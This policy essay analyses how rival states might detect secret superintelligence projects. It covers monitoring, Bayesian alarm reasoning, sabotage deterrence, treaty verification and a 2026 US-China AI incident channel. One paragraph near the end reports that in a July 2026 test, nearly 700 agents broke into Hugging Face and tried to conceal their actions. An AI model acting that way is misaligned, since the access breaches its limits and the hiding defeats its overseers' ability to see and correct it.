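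Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks AI may progress in bursts, too fast for a rival to recognize a breakthrough and react. Shulman and Armstrong had the same worry about a covert intelligence explosion. If they are right, the second example is more realistic.

### What a large project leaves in view

Before 2022, most writers pictured AI research as leaving few traces. The largest projects now need many thousands of specialized chips, which come from a small number of suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes limits on training practical to verify. They would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power measurements, public sources, whistleblowers, inspections of suspicious sites and intelligence agencies' work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and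 Scher (2025) also judged that AI projects are probably easy to see at present, but warned that this could change if developers train their systems differently.

The table lists what North might look for in South.

| What North looks for | What it could learn | What it could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre under construction | where it is, how big it is and roughly when it will open | who will use it, and for what |
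| Electricity use and cooling | whether the centre is running, and roughly how many chips it holds | whether it is training a new model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | how much computing power South can assemble | where smuggled or stockpiled chips have gone |
| Hiring, and scientists who stop publishing | that a project may have started | how well it is going |
| Staff who talk | the project's purpose, its progress and any broken promises | whether the source is mistaken, or a plant |
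| A new use for a known centre | perhaps a change in power use, or slower service for customers | whether South is only doing repairs |
| A new algorithm | very little until South uses it in public | how much computing power South still needs |
| An unreleased model | only what insiders or stolen test results reveal | how it compares with North's own best model |

A halt in scientific publishing has revealed a weapons programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A similar halt would be a weaker sign for AI, because companies already keep so much of their research private that it would hardly stand out.

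Arnold thinks watchers who focus on computing power, chips and data centres will miss new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. His main example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

The surprise is weaker evidence than it seems. The month before R1 came out, DeepSeek had published the model it was built on, so the Americans needed closer reading of DeepSeek's work more than better spies. Training R1 also took a lot of computing, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by Scher and colleagues' estimate. If a good chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that would take 2,000 chips about 46 days. A government that tracked its rival's chips could have found a cluster of that size, though it would have had little reason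 to single it out.

Even a spy with full access to an unreleased model might not be able to tell how dangerous it was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same results and disagree about which of them was ahead, and in a crisis both might believe they would win a war.

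Arnold adds that a watcher has to follow many laboratories, some of them spread over several sites, though this matters less if it only tracks the leading projects. He also expects Beijing to see more than Washington does, because American laboratories have been careless about security, while Chinese firms work closely with a government that watches its own people. American agencies do get some help from Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. If he is right, Washington is more likely than Beijing to misread what it sees. In one of his examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service.

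AI's reliance on large clusters makes it hard for a state to hide a breakout that requires a new data centre, so warning in that case is much better than writers expected before 2022. But a state that already has enough chips can start a breakout with almost no outward sign, and the number of such chips is growing.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose North thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that South has a secret project. If there is one, North's monitoring raises an alarm 60 per cent of the time. If there isn't, it raises an alarm anyway 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, the chance of a secret project after an alarm is

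(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57.

In 1,000 such situations, South has a secret project in 100, of which North detects 60 and misses 40. In the other 900, North gets 45 false alarms. Of its 105 alarms, 60 are real. North gets no alarm in the remaining 895 situations, but South has a secret project in 40 of them, or 4.5 per cent.

Silence usefully cuts North's suspicion by more than half. An alarm raises it almost sixfold, but only to slightly above even odds. These results depend heavily on what North believed at the start. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An analyst who agrees with them might start at 2 per cent, and the same alarm would raise her estimate to 20 per cent. A colleague who starts at 30 per cent would end at 84. The two could then accuse each other of ignoring the evidence,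 much as the CIA and the Air Force did over the missile gap.

A second alarm from a separate source, with the same error rates, would raise the probability from 57 per cent to 94. But if a satellite analyst and a spy's handler have both relied on the same forged document, North has had only one alarm, and the probability stays at 57 per cent.

### Hiding and bluffing

These figures assume that South does nothing to change them. If South hid its projects well enough to cut North's chance of detecting one from 60 per cent to 20, then even when North received no warning, there would be an 8.6 per cent chance of a secret project, only slightly below the 10 per cent North began with. The hidden Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of such concealment.

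Bluffing makes alarms less reliable. If South stages enough suspicious activity to raise North's false-alarm rate from 5 to 30 per cent, the chance that an alarm reflects a real project is only 18 per cent. South could then start a real project and count on North to dismiss the evidence. But North might also believe the bluff and attack.

A state may exaggerate its progress or hide it, depending on what it fears. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force because he wanted the Americans to think him strong. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress and to use AI systems to help design the disinformation. A threat to attack advanced projects therefore gives their owners a strong reason to hide them, which makes it harder to know when to carry out the threat.

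### Talk, race or attack

After the alarm, North has to act on a 57 per cent chance. Suppose it considers only attacking South's project or leaving it alone. Let *a* be the cost of attacking when there is no secret project, and *b* the cost of leaving a real one alone. Attacking has the lower expected cost when the probability of a project is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, North should attack if it is more than 50 per cent sure. If a needless attack on a nuclear power is three times as bad as a missed project, North should wait until it is 75 per cent sure. But if a missed project is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. North's starting estimate of 10 per cent is already above that, so it would attack unless its monitoring raised no alarm.

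This calculation is crude because it assumes the attack would work, but it shows how a government that regards a rival's success as the end of its independence could justify war to itself on very thin evidence. Arnold describes how this reasoning could spread to both sides. Each expects the other to strike if it believes its rival is close to success, so each is tempted to strike first. Better monitoring would help both, mostly by making a lack of warning signs more convincing evidence that the rival is not close.

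North could instead ask South for an explanation, at some risk to its sources. North would learn nothing from a denial alone, because South would deny having a secret project whether it had one or not. South would have to offer evidence that a guilty government would find hard to produce, such as a visit to the building. In October 1962 the Americans could show the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but a photograph of a data centre would persuade few ambassadors that South had a secret project.

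A third possibility is that North speeds up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) modelled two states that can either pause or race, and assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. As in earlier race models, the states were most tempted to race when they were nearly level.

A simplified calculation with their 15 per cent shows why. Count a safe victory as 1, a rival's safe victory as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. If two level states both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one of them could make sure of winning by racing alone, racing would be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 if *C* is below about 2.3. A state so far ahead that it will win anyway gets 1 by pausing and has nothing to gain from racing. An alarm that South has caught up could therefore end North's restraint, unless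 North fears losing control of its own system much more than it wants to win.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states also race more readily when they are surer that superintelligence is possible. News that a rival has nearly built it is strong evidence that it is possible. North's government might have paused partly because it doubted this. The alarm would remove that doubt, as well as the belief that North was ahead.

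### The threat to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence based on sabotage. They expected great powers to treat a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and to disable the project before it succeeded. If both sides expected this, neither would make the bid. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage would start with cyberattacks on data centres and could go as far as military strikes on computing and power facilities.

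Espionage supports the threat, because each side has to know when the other is getting close. This is the most ambitious use of spying in the literature on AI races. The spies would look for information about capabilities, although Arnold notes that the same access could let them steal techniques and help their own side get ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted the two powers to communicate, work on verification, and put data centres in remote places where an attack would not kill civilians.

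MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no treaty and very little trust. Its critics think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a government knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons, while AI progress has no such moment. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that stable deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM in its present form does not meet these conditions.

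Arnold objects that even a clear red line would be hard to monitor. A watcher could lose the race by missing a rival's advance, or start a needless conflict by misreading an ordinary project. He also doubts that either side would tolerate spying as the Cold War rivals did, because in a contest for lasting dominance each would have strong reason to keep the other's spies out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly anticipated this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to find ways of distinguishing dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody would disable a data centre that only ran consumer services. They thought AI could help with verification in the far future, when development might need fewer chips in one place. Arnold answers that such tools might arrive after the dangerous period had begun, but he suggests that better measures of progress and agreed thresholds for action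 could fix MAIM's problems.

In their September 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the prediction behind the strategy, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They hoped that measures to stabilize the standoff would work. The prediction is plausible, but it applies to badly informed governments as much as to well-informed ones. If states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises, the quality of their information matters even more, and Arnold's objection becomes a reason to worry about the situation that already exists.

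Barnett and Scher also argue that a standoff based on sabotage needs laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their systems, yet open enough for a rival state to see their progress and interfere. No company can set its security that precisely. If laboratories follow the usual advice and keep foreign intelligence services out, the rival government cannot see their progress, and the standoff depends on that government's confidence. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in this situation and low under the international halt they prefer.

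Karl Mueller sorts the options of a state that fears such an attack into protecting its project, threatening to retaliate and reassuring the attacker (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers published by RAND). Protection often means hiding the project, which leaves the rival with less information. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Only reassurance, for example by sharing information or technology, gives the rival a more accurate picture. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a project that poses no danger could still provoke an attack.

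Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. The false alarms described above support Kreps's worry about uncertainty but not her remedy, because a faster race also leaves less time to check an alarm.

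### Monitoring under a treaty

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would use many of the same spies and satellites as MAIM, but to answer easier questions. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training R1 would have broken the ban. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

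At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about four years to complete a run at the upper limit, and a hidden cluster of 2,000 would need 12 days. Monitors could therefore afford to miss a few scattered chips, but they would have to catch anyone who was gathering thousands. Once the cluster was running, they would have almost no time. (A single run at the limit would not give anyone a decisive lead, so the real margin would be wider.)

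Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the declared chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later detect whether they are running an existing model or training a new one, which would mean fewer inspections. The treaty would also support separate American and Chinese efforts to monitor each other, much as the SALT accords protected each side's national technical means of verification.

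An alarm would then lead to an inspection before anyone considered an attack. Suppose the alarm leaves North 57 per cent sure that South has a project. Inspectors would find a real project 90 per cent of the time, and if there were none, they would wrongly report one in 1 per cent of cases. If they report a project, North can be 99 per cent sure. If they find nothing, its suspicion drops to 12 per cent, slightly above its level before the alarm. North would probably want a second visit, but it would have no good case for war. South would have to accept the usual trade-off between transparency and security each time it opened a building.

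Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposed agreement, and that it would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information. They also want to restrict some research, because better algorithms could let a smaller cluster do dangerous work, but research would be much harder to monitor than chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest in the RAND collection that leading states and companies could instead form a cartel and require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. This would reduce false alarms about honest projects, but a state planning a secret breakout would leave the watermark off.

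Nor does good warning guarantee a good response, as the years before North Korea's first nuclear test showed.

### A channel for incidents

The United States and China have no treaty of this kind, but in 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for asking each other about alarms. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

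Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to create a communication channel for such incidents and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical, except that the Americans used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese used "AI".

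Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out that the White House text did not specify who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would require its use. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had similar cases in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that accessed computers in the other country without permission. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

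A channel of this kind could keep one country from mistaking an AI incident for a deliberate attack by the other. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what they had done. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think a sabotage campaign had begun. A prompt call from Washington, with technical evidence that Chinese investigators could check, might persuade Beijing that it had not. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

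Suspecting a secret project differs from responding to an incident that has already happened, because a government is trying to hide the breakout. The September announcements don't oblige either side to say how far its laboratories have got or what a data centre is for. A worried government could still use the channel to ask, but it would have to decide how much of its evidence to reveal, and the other side could refuse to answer. Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

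In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments' talks to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side might learn something about the other's capabilities if officials compare real test results, but not if they compare only testing methods.

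Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This would be hard to verify from outside, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

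Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that the American government issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the meeting. The rules may slow Chinese developers down but also make them harder to monitor. A company that rents out chips can see at least how much computing its customers use, but American agencies will not be able to see this for a data centre that China builds for itself.
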